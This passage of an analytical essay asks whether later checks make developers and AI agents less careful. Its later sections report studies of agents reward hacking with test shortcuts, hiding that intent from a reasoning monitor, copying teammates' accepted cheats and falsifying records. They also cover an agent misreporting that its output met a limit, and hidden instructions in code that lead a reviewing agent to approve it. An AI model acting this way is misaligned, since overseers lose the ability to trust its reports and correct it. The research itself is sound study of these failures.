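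Microsoft defended its approach in *Windows 10 Quality approach for a complex ecosystem* (2018), explaining that it had moved basic functional testing to its developers "to deliver higher quality code from the start". Other teams still tested the whole system, and volunteers tried early versions. Calls and chats to customer support had fallen steadily for three years while the number of Windows 10 machines rose. The previous update, from April 2018, had the highest customer rating of any version of Windows 10.

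Those measures barely reflect rare disasters. Windows 10 was running on more than 700 million devices, so a fault that wiped files on one machine in 100,000 would affect about 7,000 people and barely change the average. If Microsoft released the update to 1% of machines first, about 70 people would lose files. Someone would then have to find their reports among all the others and recognise what they meant.

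Windows Central's *Should Microsoft brag about Windows Insider Program success* reports that people told Microsoft about the file deletion early, but Microsoft mistook their reports for another bug that it had already fixed. According to Neowin's *Has the Windows Insider Program become too big for its own good*, volunteers' reports give little information about what causes a problem, and professional testers would be much better at providing it. Losing testers may therefore have hurt Microsoft's ability to understand the fault more than its ability to notice it.

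Losing testers was probably not the only cause of Microsoft's quality problems. MSPoweruser's *Microsoft accused of a fundamentally flawed Windows 10 development process* summarises an Ars Technica investigation that traced the flaws in Microsoft's process back to Windows 7, which came out while the company still had thousands of testers.

Complaints about Windows have continued. Ars Technica's *Microsoft's "commitment to Windows quality" starts with overhaul of beta program* (2026) reports that Microsoft acknowledged them and reorganised its volunteer testing. Microsoft also made a senior leader the "Directly Responsible Individual" for each priority area, such as the taskbar or reliability, according to Windows Central's *I got an inside look at the plan*. Windows has changed in so many other ways since 2014 that its recent faults are weak evidence about the decision to merge developers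 and testers. But twelve years after that decision, Microsoft evidently still saw a need to make clear who was responsible for quality.

### What developers needed to own their code

Online services made it much easier to give testing back to developers. In July 2015, representatives of ten companies, including Facebook, Google, Microsoft and Netflix, met to compare how they released software. *The Top 10 Adages in Continuous Deployment* (Parnin, Helms and colleagues, 2017) describes the practices the companies shared, drawing also on a survey of 17 teams. The companies relied heavily on automated tests. Some released a change to a small group of users first and halted the release if the measurements looked wrong, much as a Toyota worker can stop the line.

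Many companies also practised "change ownership", meaning that developers are on call to deal with their own defects. At Facebook, a change went live in one of the two daily releases only if its developer had confirmed she was on standby. If the date search crashed, she would hear about it within minutes and have to fix it. Instagram and Red Hat had team members take turns at customer support. These arrangements make defects that reach users more trouble for the people who wrote the code, and also give them information they need to write it better.

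Quick release makes that information more useful because a developer who hears about a crash the day after she wrote the code can still remember how it works. Parnin and colleagues contrast this with an estimate from 1981 that a fault costing $100 to fix during coding would cost $1,000 during testing and $10,000 after release. They argue that with daily releases the cost hardly rises if someone finds the fault soon, although a fault that nobody notices for a year is still as expensive to fix as before.

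Being on call also ties a fault to a particular person, which a general policy of shared responsibility may not do. Microsoft (2016), in *Creating a culture of modern engineering within Microsoft IT*, wanted every team member to share equal responsibility for quality and wanted whoever was available to deal with problems. It advised managers to evaluate the team as a whole to encourage cooperation. In the automation-monitoring experiment, people with a partner did worse when they expected only the team to be evaluated. Programmers are less anonymous than those participants because they can usually see who changed a line of code, but they may still do worse work if only the team is evaluated, a risk Microsoft does not mention.

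*Exploring Emotional Intelligence in Software Testing* (2026) notes that developers now write and own tests and that testers have lost the separate phase in which they could hold up a release. Yet companies often still hold testers responsible for failures that nobody caught. These testers have to persuade developers to fix problems, and may take the blame if the developers refuse.

These methods suit some products better than others. A web service can switch off a broken search feature and restore it the same afternoon, but switching off a Windows update does not bring back the files it deleted. Parnin and colleagues accept that products with strict safety requirements may not be able to adopt continuous deployment fully. They also warn that teams releasing very often may have too little time to test different configurations and can leave common features such as accessibility untested.

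At the ten companies, Parnin and colleagues also saw a resurgence of code review, in which another engineer reads a change before it goes live. They attributed this to the developers, who were keener to have someone look at their code when its defects would soon be public.

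## Does heavy review make the people who build and use agents less careful?

The developers at those ten companies who wanted more code review had written the code themselves. A developer who uses an AI agent can submit code she has never read, so the reviewer may be the first person to look at it. She may skip reading it because she expects the reviewer to find the mistakes, which would be the old problem with inspection departments. Or she may skip it because the agent writes faster than she can read, which would happen with or without a reviewer.

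### Code that its own submitter has not read

Programmers call low-quality AI output "slop". In *An Endless Stream of AI Slop*, Baltes, Cheong and Treude (2026) collected 1,154 posts about it from Reddit and Hacker News, and found something to classify in 978 of them. A common complaint was about pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that someone else must accept. One reviewer asked the people submitting a change whether they knew what their code did. They didn't, and the change was rejected. Another reviewer described feeling like "the first human being to ever lay eyes on this code". One team of six reviewers was getting 30 pull requests a day.

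Another reviewer complained that submitters were using him to do their job. He worked out what was wrong with the code, and they passed his comments to the AI as its next prompt. His checking had replaced the submitters' own, which is close to what critics said about inspection departments.

The posts can't show how common this is. Baltes and colleagues searched for the exact phrase "ai slop" and dropped one thread because it was about using AI successfully, so their sample consists mainly of people with complaints.

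Someone might behave this way to save time, though. Suppose a developer can have an agent write a patch in 5 minutes and submit it unread, with a 10% chance that the reviewer accepts it. Reading and correcting the patch would take her another two hours and raise the chance to 80%. On average, she spends 50 minutes per accepted patch if she is careless and more than two and a half hours if she is careful. If each review takes half an hour, the reviewer spends an average of five hours per accepted patch on her careless work and less than 40 minutes on her careful work. Her carelessness therefore nearly doubles the total time the two of them spend on each accepted patch.

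The reviewer in this example rejects every bad patch, but this doesn't deter the developer from rushing, because she loses only five minutes each time. Taylor's inspector could deter a machinist because a rejected shaft had taken a lot of work to make.

Baltes and colleagues call this a tragedy of the commons, in which each person saves time by using up a shared resource, here the reviewers' attention. The open-source project curl closed its bug bounty, which paid people for reporting security flaws, after AI-generated reports took up its maintainers' time without identifying valid flaws.

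But review did not necessarily cause the carelessness. Without a reviewer, the developer in the example would have even less reason to read her patch, unless she had to deal with the consequences herself. The most frequent theme in the posts, in 256 of the 978, was outside pressure to produce slop, such as a job market that rewards a busy profile on GitHub, where many projects keep their code. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) reports two other reasons for limited checking that have nothing to do with a later reviewer. Developers admitted to checking agents' work less closely when it was only a prototype, and they found it hard to check code they had not written.

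Developers have responded with a norm that many of the posts endorse: "It's not AI's code, it's my code". One organisation forbids shifting responsibility to AI. Some teams also make submitters review their own changes before a colleague sees them, or refuse changes of more than 500 lines. These practical rules matter because ownership takes more than accepting blame. A submitter who can't follow the code can't correct it, even after promising to answer for it.

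Reviewers seem to want much the same thing. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries. About 78% said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common, and 26% called low-effort AI submissions from newcomers a major problem. The respondents did not reject AI code as such. Of those who gave a substantive answer about how their communication had changed, 60% mentioned asking for tests or other concrete evidence that the code worked, and 29% mentioned asking a person to take ownership. One wrote, "I am reviewing the submitter's work, not the model's output."

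Hora and Robbes, cited by Rahman and colleagues, found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most popular projects on GitHub. About three-quarters of those policies required human involvement, and half required people to disclose their use of AI. A survey of reviewers' demands cannot show whether submitters check their code more carefully after a project adopts such a policy.

### Answering to a colleague or to a model

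Companies can also have an AI model review the code, which changes whom the engineer who wrote it answers to. For *Accountability in Code Review* (2025), Alami, Jensen and Ernst interviewed 16 software engineers and then ran four focus groups. The interviewees said personal standards, integrity, pride and reputation made them feel accountable for their code. In the focus groups, engineers spent an hour on reviews by their peers and another on reviews by a large language model.

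Participants shared accountability with colleagues who reviewed their code. One said that a reviewer who approves a change is "also on the line at that point". They could not share accountability with the model, and one participant concluded that he would be "the only person responsible". Another expected "less accountability" because there would be "no reputation in the game".

These answers suggest opposite effects. In the earlier effort model, a defect that gets past review may have worse consequences for the author when no colleague shares the blame. But the consequences of a caught defect may be milder if no colleague sees it. The author could become more or less careful, depending on which change is larger.

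Alami, Cassee and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement in Code Review*, heard something similar from 20 engineers who received reviews from both peers and ChatGPT. One said that anyone relying on ChatGPT would have "no one to blame but myself when things go wrong". But the engineers submitted their code before they saw either kind of review, so the study could not show whether they would have written it more carefully for a colleague. Participants in the focus groups also distrusted the model, though they praised many of its comments. Models have improved a great deal since early 2024, and authors who trust the reviewer may be more tempted to rely on it to catch their mistakes.

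A much larger collection of opinions is more favourable to review. For *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) gathered 38,709 articles and Reddit threads and used language models to classify a sample of 3,100. From these they built, largely by hand, a causal theory with 26 factors and 67 links between them.

Its main causal chain begins when agents produce more code. Each reviewer then has more to read, reads it less closely and misses more defects. Polished code makes this worse because it looks safe. Reading less closely also leaves the team understanding less of its own program, which makes its later reviews worse.

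In this theory, close review helps to create ownership. One practitioner wrote, "When no human has deeply reviewed the logic, nobody owns it". The complaint about inspection departments is the opposite, that they weaken producers' ownership of quality. Both can be true, because a machinist knew how he had made his shaft whether or not anyone inspected it, while review may be the only time anyone on a team learns how agent-written code works.

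Another practitioner claimed that review quality improves when a team bans "the AI did it" as an excuse, because authors then know that they own the output. This is the closest the theory comes to addressing how careful authors are. Its 17 numbered propositions are about how well reviewers work and what follows from that, and they do not include the claim that authors check less when they expect a review.

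Agarwal and colleagues offer the theory as a set of claims to test. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) warns that practitioners' blogs and forum posts may be biased. A company that sells a review tool has a reason to describe a crisis in reviewing.

### When is it worth checking an agent's work?

A worker can hand in an agent's output unread even if he isn't lazy and has no reviewer to rely on. In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) model a worker who can do a task himself, hand in an AI's result unread, or check the AI's result and redo the task himself if he finds an error. He chooses the option that suits him best, given the effort each takes and its chance of success.

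Let *p*ₐ be the chance that the AI gets the task right and *p*ᵥᵥ the chance that the worker does. He gains *b* from a success, loses *l* from a failure and spends *c* on doing the task himself. If he puts effort *s* into checking, he finds a share *φ*(*s*) of the AI's errors, at a cost of *v*(*s*). Checking is then worth

(1 − *p*ₐ) × [(*b* + *l*) × *p*ᵥᵥ − *c*] × *φ*(*s*) − *v*(*s*)

He checks only if the first bit of effort gains him more than it costs.

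In the paper's numerical example, the worker gains 8 from a success and loses 6 from a failure. The AI succeeds 65% of the time and the worker 75%, and each unit of checking effort lowers the worker's payoff by 1. If the effort of doing the task himself lowers his payoff by 2.5, redoing a failed task is worth 8 on average. It turns a loss of 6 into a gain of 8 three times out of four, which is worth 10.5 before subtracting his effort. Since the AI fails 35% of the time, finding every error would be worth 2.8 per task. He therefore doesn't check at all unless his effort finds errors at a rate of at least 36% per unit (1 divided by 2.8).

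The model has no reviewer. Suppose we add one who catches all the worker's errors. The worker still misses the gain of 8 but no longer suffers the loss of 6. Finding an error himself is now worth only 3.5 to him, and he needs to find errors at a rate of 82% per unit of effort before checking is worthwhile. Many workers who used to check would stop. If the reviewer's criticism hurt the worker more than the original loss of 6, he would have more reason to check than he did without a reviewer.

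A company can counter this by rewarding workers for checking, provided it can observe them doing so. If it pays 0.2 for each unit of effort, the worker without a reviewer needs a rate of only 29% instead of 36%. Huang and colleagues find that such a reward leads more workers to check and reduces the harm from unchecked delegation, although it helps some workers more than others. However, a company sees only traces of checking. A log can show that a developer opened a file and ran the tests, but not whether she thought about the result.

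The model also implies that a better AI can make results worse. A quicker worker, for example, might spend only 1 on doing the task himself and succeed 75% of the time. Using an AI that succeeds 65% of the time would save him that 1 but lose him 1.4 on average through extra failures, so he does the work himself. If the AI improves to 70%, the average loss falls to 0.7 and he hands the task over. If he is also poor at spotting errors, he won't check the result, and his success rate falls from 75% to 70%.

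Huang and colleagues illustrate the model with data on a clinician who read 38 sets of chest X-rays. The clinician got 17 completely right alone and 15 with the AI's help, but spent about a third less time on each set with the help. The AI alone got 14. The clinician's lower score with the AI fits the model, but the difference is only two sets, and Huang and colleagues present the data only as an example of how to estimate the model's quantities.

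### Do reviewers still read the code?

The best-known worry about human review of agents is that reviewers stop paying attention. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 11,429 reviews of AI agents' pull requests on GitHub, made by 400 repeat reviewers over seven months. The reviewers approved 27.9% of the changes in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth. The rise was smaller between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, from 30.1% to 36.8%. Comments on particular lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

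Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over roughly the same period, so the reviewers were not becoming more lenient about everything. Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, because the people who approved more also commented less. But better code would also get more approvals and need fewer comments. The agents received updates during those months, and the study did not measure the quality of their code.

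Even if the reviewers did become careless, the people who set the agents to work may have been as careful as ever.

Agarwal and colleagues, by contrast, found that human review of agent-written changes became more common. In mid-2025, more than half of the agent-written changes that projects accepted had received no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for human-written changes. Both findings could be right, since people may have begun to review more of the agents' changes while looking less closely at each.

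In the same data, the producer is hard to separate from the checker. For 40.1% of agent-written pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had started the agent, compared with 21.5% for human-written ones. Agent code gets less independent review than human code if that developer counts as the author, which would make this self-inspection, but more if she counts as a reviewer.

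An experiment can hold the code constant. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) used eye tracking while people reviewed short Python files in which a label attributed some of the code to an invented AI tool. Reviewers spent more time on the labelled code and scrutinised it as closely as the unlabelled code. But they had at most ten minutes per file, so the study cannot show how they would behave after their hundredth review.

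None of these studies isolates the effect of review on how careful submitters are. Researchers could test this by giving developers the same tasks and the same agent, telling a random half at the start that a colleague will review the result, and comparing the groups' first-pass yields. A third group could be told to expect review by a model. For now, the evidence shows only that some people hand in agents' work unread and leave reviewers to find the faults. The ease of producing code and weak penalties seem to explain this at least as well as the presence of a reviewer does.

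### Should mandatory human review end?

In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that companies should stop requiring a person to review every change. He thinks agents can now find defects, enforce a consistent style and explain changes to the team more cheaply than people can. Developers at large companies spend 10% to 15% of their working hours on review.

Monperrus is particularly critical of the arrangement many companies adopted first, in which agents write the code and people must approve it. A reviewer is unlikely to spot a subtle error in a long, plausible change, and approves it because it looks right and the tests pass. Changes therefore wait in a queue for a review that only appears to make them safe. Monperrus would have an independent agent review the code and call in a person when it is unsure. He would keep human approval for changes that are risky, involve a new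 architecture or fall under regulation.

The volume of code supports him. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites a practitioner who said a week's changes had grown from a few hundred lines to between 10,000 and 20,000. At 500 lines an hour, reading 15,000 lines would take 30 hours.

His claim that people already approve agents' code automatically has weaker support. The paper he cites is from 2015, long before coding agents. In the data from Yu and colleagues, even the most experienced reviewers approved the change in fewer than half of their reviews, although many of the other reviews contained only comments and an approval may have followed.

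A more serious objection is that a reviewing agent may share the blind spots of the agent that wrote the code. If the reviewing agent misses 20 of every 100 defects, a second reviewing agent with the same blind spots will miss all 20 too, while a person who finds a quarter of them will catch five. Monperrus accepts the risk and recommends using several different models, including specialised ones for security. He also concedes that an attacker could hide instructions in the code telling the reviewing agent to approve it, and that there is no complete defence against this.

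Other critics worry that people will stop learning how the software works. *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (2025) argues that review must remain grounded in human understanding if people are to keep control of software as it develops. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* cites an experiment in which coding agents helped people complete a first task but left them understanding the code less well. Their advantage largely disappeared when they had to extend the program without the agent. Under Monperrus's own proposal, the reviewing agent calls in a person for difficult cases, and she needs to understand the program. A hurried approval wouldn't teach her much either, and he suggests pair programming and mentoring instead.

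Approval by an agent also raises the question of who answers for a defect it missed. Monperrus discusses this mainly for ethical harms, which he thinks companies should deal with when they set requirements and monitor the product. For ordinary bugs, it would most obviously be the developer who submitted the change, much as Microsoft's developers answered for their own testing after the company merged the developer and tester jobs. That might make her more careful. But his proposal replaces human review with review by an agent, so she could still rely on the reviewer to catch her mistakes, and she would no longer have to face a colleague who had found them.

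His case is strongest for routine changes that a company can quickly reverse. He keeps human approval for dangerous changes, so much of the disagreement is about which changes need it.

### Where companies put the protection

Companies that train agents face a similar choice between preventing problems at the source and checking for them later. For example, a company that wants to keep criminals from using its model for cyberattacks could remove material about cyberattacks from the training data, so that the model never becomes as good at them.

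Alternatively, it could leave the material in and release the model to the public with safeguards that block dangerous requests. Organisations that defend computer systems could apply for a version with fewer safeguards.

The second choice can be as careful as the first, because skill at finding security flaws is not simply a defect, as a shaft that is too thin would be. Defenders need it to repair software, and attackers can use it to break in. Removing it from the training data takes it away from both, while a safeguard lets the company decide who gets it. That works only as long as the company controls access to the model. If it publishes the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy, anyone running their own copy can leave out the company's filters. A company that plans to publish the weights therefore has much more reason to act during training.

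Strong safeguards could make the people who train a model less careful, if they assumed the safeguards would stop anything harmful. Researchers would need to measure how often each model produces harmful output before any safeguard acts, and whether that rate rises when its trainers expect better safeguards. A test of hacking skill can't answer this, because it measures what the model can do rather than how carefully anyone trained it.

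## Do AI agents take less care when a check will follow?

Researchers can measure an AI agent's care by what it does, though nobody knows whether it feels responsible for anything. A careful coding agent runs the tests, opens the files its change affects, and fixes or reports the errors it finds before handing over the work. Asking the agent is a poor substitute for observing it. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) found that what agents said about responsibility had little to do with how they behaved in shared decisions.

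First-pass yield matters as much as the number of checks an agent makes. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026), agents on higher effort settings checked their own work more but did not reliably get better results. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest effort reported that its output met a numerical limit, but the task's verifier found that it did not. A low-effort run of the same model passed. Researchers also have to hold the harness constant, because some harnesses remind the agent to check its work (*Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, 2026).

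A later check could affect how much care an agent takes if the task instructions mention the check. Training could also have this effect, if the developer rewards the model for passing the check or trains it on a written account of its role that mentions other safeguards.

### Sharing the job with other agents

In *Audit Without Verification*, Arslan (2026) simulated a supply chain with six agents, each handling one step, from certifying the raw material to receiving the goods at a shop. Half the runs contained a defect, such as a missing document or a quantity that contradicted earlier records. Every agent filed a report and could raise the alarm. Some instructions made each agent individually responsible for flagging problems, and others made the group responsible. Arslan sent 345,600 requests each to GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5.

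Before collecting the data, Arslan registered a prediction that shared responsibility would do more damage as the number of companies in the chain rose from one to six. The results did not support it. In an exploratory comparison, Arslan scored each set of instructions by how often at least one agent raised the alarm in defective runs, minus how often at least one did so in clean runs. Individual responsibility raised this score by 3.8 percentage points for GPT-4.1 mini and 5.9 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

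The size of the gap depended on the wording. The most emphatic of three versions told the agent that the duty was "yours alone" and produced gaps of 9.3 and 9.6 points. With the two plainer versions, GPT-4.1 mini's gaps were 0.8 and 1.4 points, too small to distinguish from zero, while Claude Haiku's were 5.2 and 2.8 points.

Arslan also tested matching instructions about documentation, with the language of responsibility removed. The effect reversed: the individual version lowered the score by 4.6 points for one model and 4.7 for the other. Social loafing cannot explain why an individual duty would make an agent worse at spotting defects. The agents may have given more attention to whatever their instructions stressed, in this case documentation.

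These agents were peers, and none of them saw another's report. A run also counted as a success if any of the six raised the alarm, so it could have succeeded even if the other five were careless.

*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) also studies peers. An agent can earn a reward by answering an easy question of its own, or it can give up some reward to discover a hazard in another agent's case and warn that agent. In one version, the easy answer is worth 0.35, and the team wins a prize worth 1 if the agent checks. If checking deducts another 0.10, the agent gives up 0.45 by checking, so it gains only if its share of the prize is more than 45%. The team as a whole gains from the check whatever the agent's share.

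GPT-5.6 Sol never checked when its share was slightly too small to make checking worthwhile, and always checked when its share was just large enough. Nemotron-3 Ultra did almost the same. Claude Opus 4.8 checked in 15% of decisions just below that threshold and in all of those just above it. All three behaved like the producer in the earlier effort model, and unlike Bertović's human inspectors, who were careful even when they had almost nothing at stake.

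Two other models did not switch at that point. Muse Spark 1.1 checked more often when its share was larger, but it checked more than half the time at every share and cost that Malenfant tried. Fable 5, another Anthropic model, checked in 98% of the decisions where checking left it worse off, although it had understood the payoffs perfectly. In some of its written explanations, it acknowledged the loss and put the other agent's safety first. But in a version where both agents made their own choices throughout, Fable 5 checked in 56% of episodes when checking was free and in 6% when it cost 0.15.

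### When the instructions mention a checker

In *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Shehata and Li (2026) tested a setup closer to an inspection department. They asked GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to find an identification number by following three linked facts through many distracting log entries. The prompt also included a wrong number, presented as a preliminary guess. Some prompts mentioned no auditors, while others said that one, two, three or five auditors would evaluate the answer and correct any errors.

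The researchers placed the task in three sets of background text, which gave nine combinations of model and text. In eight of them, announcing a single auditor changed accuracy by at most 4 points. In the ninth, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 98% to 25%, although it adopted the wrong number in only 7% of its answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro showed a sign of greater care. It explicitly rejected the wrong number in 95% to 97% of its answers when one auditor was announced, compared with 76% to 88% without the announcement, but its accuracy did not improve.

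The widespread collapse in accuracy came with two auditors. On texts from a software benchmark, GPT-5.4's accuracy was 97% with one auditor and 23% with two. But the prompts with two or more auditors also stated that the auditors had already agreed on the wrong number. Shehata and Li call this "cognitive loafing", but a model that adopts a stated consensus is conforming, which is a different fault from making less effort because someone else will check. Loafing should also get worse in larger groups. GPT-5.4's accuracy on those texts instead rose to 37% with five auditors, although the mix of auditors had also changed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost never adopted the wrong number in any condition.

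Auditors can defer to producers in much the same way. In Arslan's supply chain, a separate model tried to work out where each defect had entered. In the GPT-4.1 mini runs where no agent had suggested the right step, this auditor found it 4% of the time when given the agents' reports and 60% of the time when given the original documents. Deleting the one clause in each report that named a suspected step raised its success to 45%. An agent that relied on such an auditor to correct its mistakes would often have them confirmed instead.

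In *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?*, Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues (2025) gave a small open-weight model, GPT-OSS-20B, the same calculations under two instructions. One said that a reviewer would look at the reasoning and asked for the steps. The other asked only for the answer, as briefly as possible. Over 24 runs in each condition, the model wrote more than 1,000 extra characters per response when told about the reviewer. Compared with the other condition, it got one more answer wrong at the medium reasoning setting and two more right at the high setting. The extra length may have had nothing to do with the reviewer, because the instructions also asked for different amounts of detail.

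Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Language Models Cross the Line?*, better isolated the effect of announcing a check. Seven open-weight models filled in records, such as tax reports and medical claims, from a set of facts. Some prompts added that someone might check the record. With this addition, false records became more common in 5 of the 35 combinations of model and scenario, less common in 7 and no different in 23. There was little room for improvement, because only 3.5% of records were false when the prompt did not mention an evaluation. In another set-up, where falsification was common, telling the models that they were being evaluated lowered the average rate from 32% to 25%, but most of the decreases were inconsistent across repetitions.

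Changing what the instructions treated as correct work affected these models far more than the possibility of a check did. When Qi and colleagues replaced the normal filing rule with an internal one that led to a false record, the average rate of false records rose from 1.2% to 24.8%. For example, the new rule might tell the model to give journalists a figure from the distribution ledger as an album's sales.

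Threats seem to do little to make an agent more careful. In *Trust Over Fear*, WUJI (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4 investigate nine software problems, five times under each of three sets of instructions. With no motivational wording, the agent took an average of 28 investigative steps in total on the nine problems. Warnings such as "Deliver excellence or be replaced" raised that to 31, which was not a significant difference. A prompt that expressed trust in the agent raised it to 48, and the agent found 25% more problems that the task had not mentioned.

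However, the trusting prompt was WUJI's own and included a five-step debugging method, which could account for the extra steps. An earlier round of the study is harder to use because its results list 51 hidden problems out of a total of 33. The comparison included no peers or later checker, so it shows only that instructions can change how thoroughly an agent investigates.

### An experiment that changes one sentence

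None of these experiments changes only whether the agent is told that a check will follow and then measures what it does before handing over its work. Shehata and Li's prompts with one auditor and the notice used by Qi and colleagues come close, but those experiments measured correct answers and false records.

To test this directly, researchers would give one agent the same coding tasks many times in the same harness. In a random half of the runs, the instructions would include a sentence saying that another engineer will review the change before release. In the other half, they would include an irrelevant sentence of the same length. Researchers would count the tests the agent ran, files it opened and faults it reported, then use hidden tests to measure its first-pass yield. In a third group of runs, the instructions could say that the code will go straight to users.

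Arslan's results are a reason to try several wordings. The sentence should also leave out what the reviewer looks for or already believes, because either could change the agent's work without changing how much care it takes. Researchers would need about 1,100 independent runs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in yield from 80% to 75%. That many runs is practical with agents, but researchers are unlikely to recruit 2,200 machinists.

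### Learning to pass the test

A developer can train an agent by having it attempt many tasks, scoring the results, and adjusting the agent to make high-scoring attempts more likely. If the score comes from a test, the agent learns to do whatever passes the test.

Suppose a model must write the date search for a messaging service, and a test expects a search from 1 to 5 March to return messages 14, 15 and 19. A proper solution compares each message's date with the two limits. A shortcut returns messages 14, 15 and 19 whenever someone enters those two dates. Both pass the test, but the shortcut is useless for any other search. The shortcut is an example of reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing what the task was meant to achieve.

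A machinist does something similar if he neglects the surface finish because the inspector measures only the diameter. But he has to notice what the inspector measures and decide to take advantage of it. Training can teach an AI agent the shortcut without any such decision, because an attempt that happens to use it gets a high score, which makes similar attempts more likely.

On a hard task, perhaps 1 attempt in 100 solves the problem, 4 use a shortcut and 95 fail. In that case, four of the five attempts that training reinforces are shortcuts. If the developer adds a reviewer who catches half of the shortcuts, two of the remaining three attempts are shortcuts. The reviewer has to catch more than three-quarters of the shortcuts before most of the reinforced attempts are real solutions.

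The score for a caught shortcut also matters. If it is 0, the same as for an honest failure, an agent that cannot solve the task loses nothing by trying the shortcut. Suppose that passing scores 1 and the reviewer catches 80% of shortcuts. A shortcut then scores 0.2 on average, which is better than the 0 for an honest failure. If a caught shortcut scores below −0.25, the average falls below 0 and an honest failure becomes the better choice.

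Penalties can also lead agents to hide their reward hacking. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Baker and colleagues used a monitor that read agents' reasoning to detect reward hacking. When they included the monitor's verdict in the training score and trained the agents heavily on it, the agents kept reward hacking but wrote reasoning that hid their intention.

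Malenfant saw a shortcut replace checking almost completely. An automatic method repeatedly rewrote an agent's instructions to raise its score, leaving the model unchanged. With Muse Spark 1.1, the team's success rate rose from 22% to 100%, while the share of decisions in which an agent paid to look for the hazard fell from 51% to 0.3%. The new instructions exploited the fact that the option with the highest advertised value in the game was always the dangerous one. Success fell to 12.5% when Malenfant broke the link between danger and value, and to zero when the lowest-valued option became the dangerous one. A manager who looked only at the original success rate would not have known that the agents had almost stopped checking.

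During training, a more thorough later check should usually make a model more careful, because fewer shortcuts earn a reward. The danger is a check that is easy to fool, since it can still reward shortcuts.

### What agents learn from an accepted cheat

Vaid's own experiments used agents that had already been trained, mostly GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed that test. The instructions forbade writing code to suit particular tests and told the agent to stop and explain if it could not complete the task properly. Among agents working alone, 7% cheated anyway.

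More agents cheated when the instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of 68 agents working alone with that sentence in their instructions, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 in a group without it. The agents in the comparison group, however, belonged to teams whose shared record was still empty. The added sentence defined what would count as good enough, much as the internal filing rule did in the work by Qi and colleagues. It did not reveal the check, since all the agents could already see and run the tests.

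The agents also copied one another's cheats. When the shared record showed a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Many agents still cheated when the record showed that a cheat had been rejected or penalised. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and turned down 171 of 172 cheats. The next agents saw these cheats in the record, nearly always marked as rejected, and 59 of 172 (34%) still cheated. In another experiment, the record showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat, which reduced copying only from 96% to 68%.

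One likely reason is that a rejected cheat still shows how to pass a test that no honest solution can pass. At Toyota, Kiichiro Toyoda wanted to display defective parts so that people could look for the causes. A record of rejected cheats shows the technique as well as the defect. Permission also seems to matter, because agents copied the same cheat much more often when it was labeled "accepted".

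Seeing honest teammates fail also had some effect. When agents saw six teammates submit correct code and fail, 14% of them cheated, compared with none of those that saw an empty record. Brian Harry worried that developers at Microsoft would start to ignore unreliable tests, but agents may instead find a way to pass them.

Models differed greatly. When Claude Opus 5.5 could see an accepted cheat, it still reported the faulty test in all 84 runs. Vaid's experiments show that a single wrong acceptance can lower the standard for the agents that follow, at least in some models, and that catching the cheat later only partly restores it. The percentages do not measure how often agents cheat in ordinary work, because Vaid used only programming problems with a faulty test and planted the first cheat in most of the experiments.

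### A model that is not the only safeguard

Anthropic trains Claude partly on a document it calls a constitution, which describes how it wants the model to think and behave. The version published in January 2026 says Claude is not the only safeguard against misuse, because Anthropic and the businesses that build on Claude often have independent protections.

The case for such a passage is that a model will refuse too much if it believes it is the last line of defence. Suppose people ask how a certain computer virus spreads, and 1 in 100 of them wants to cause harm. A useful answer gives an honest person a benefit of 1 and lets a malicious person do damage of 500. The average answer then does about 1 of good and 5 of damage, so the model should refuse if there are no other safeguards. If other safeguards prevent 90% of the damage, the average damage falls to 0.5. Refusing would then do more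 harm than good, mostly to the 99 in 100 people who have honest reasons for asking.

That reasoning depends on the 90% figure, which Claude usually cannot check. A business might have no protections of its own, perhaps because it assumed Claude would refuse dangerous requests, and each answer would then still do damage of 5 on average. Two factory inspectors create the same problem when each relaxes because of the other, although they can at least watch each other work.

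The passage is about misuse by other people, not whether Claude tests its own code. For Claude's own work, the constitution's standards for a good professional include being careful even if no one will check. A model could still draw the broader lesson that someone else will deal with its mistakes, since training on one kind of behaviour sometimes affects others. Anthropic could test this by training two copies of a small model, one with the passage and one without, and comparing their needless refusals and their first-pass yields on coding tasks.

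### Where the comparison with workers fails

An agent earns no wages, so unlike Taylor's pieceworkers, it gains nothing from rushing. In Malenfant's game, however, some models followed a payoff in their instructions as closely as if it were money. A builder who writes individual rewards into a prompt could therefore create an incentive to skip checks where none existed before.

Agents often have no memory between tasks unless the harness saves something from the last one. A machinist, by contrast, may discover over several months that inspectors catch most of his bad shafts, and gradually stop measuring them himself. In Vaid's experiments, when an earlier cheat had been accepted in the same conversation, 70% of agents cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the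 figures were 39% and 32%.

An agent without memory cannot gradually become careless, as workers supposedly did under inspection departments. It also cannot learn from its reviewer, so an engineer who has explained the same fault in fifty reviews will have to explain it again in the next one unless someone adds the lesson to the agent's instructions or training.

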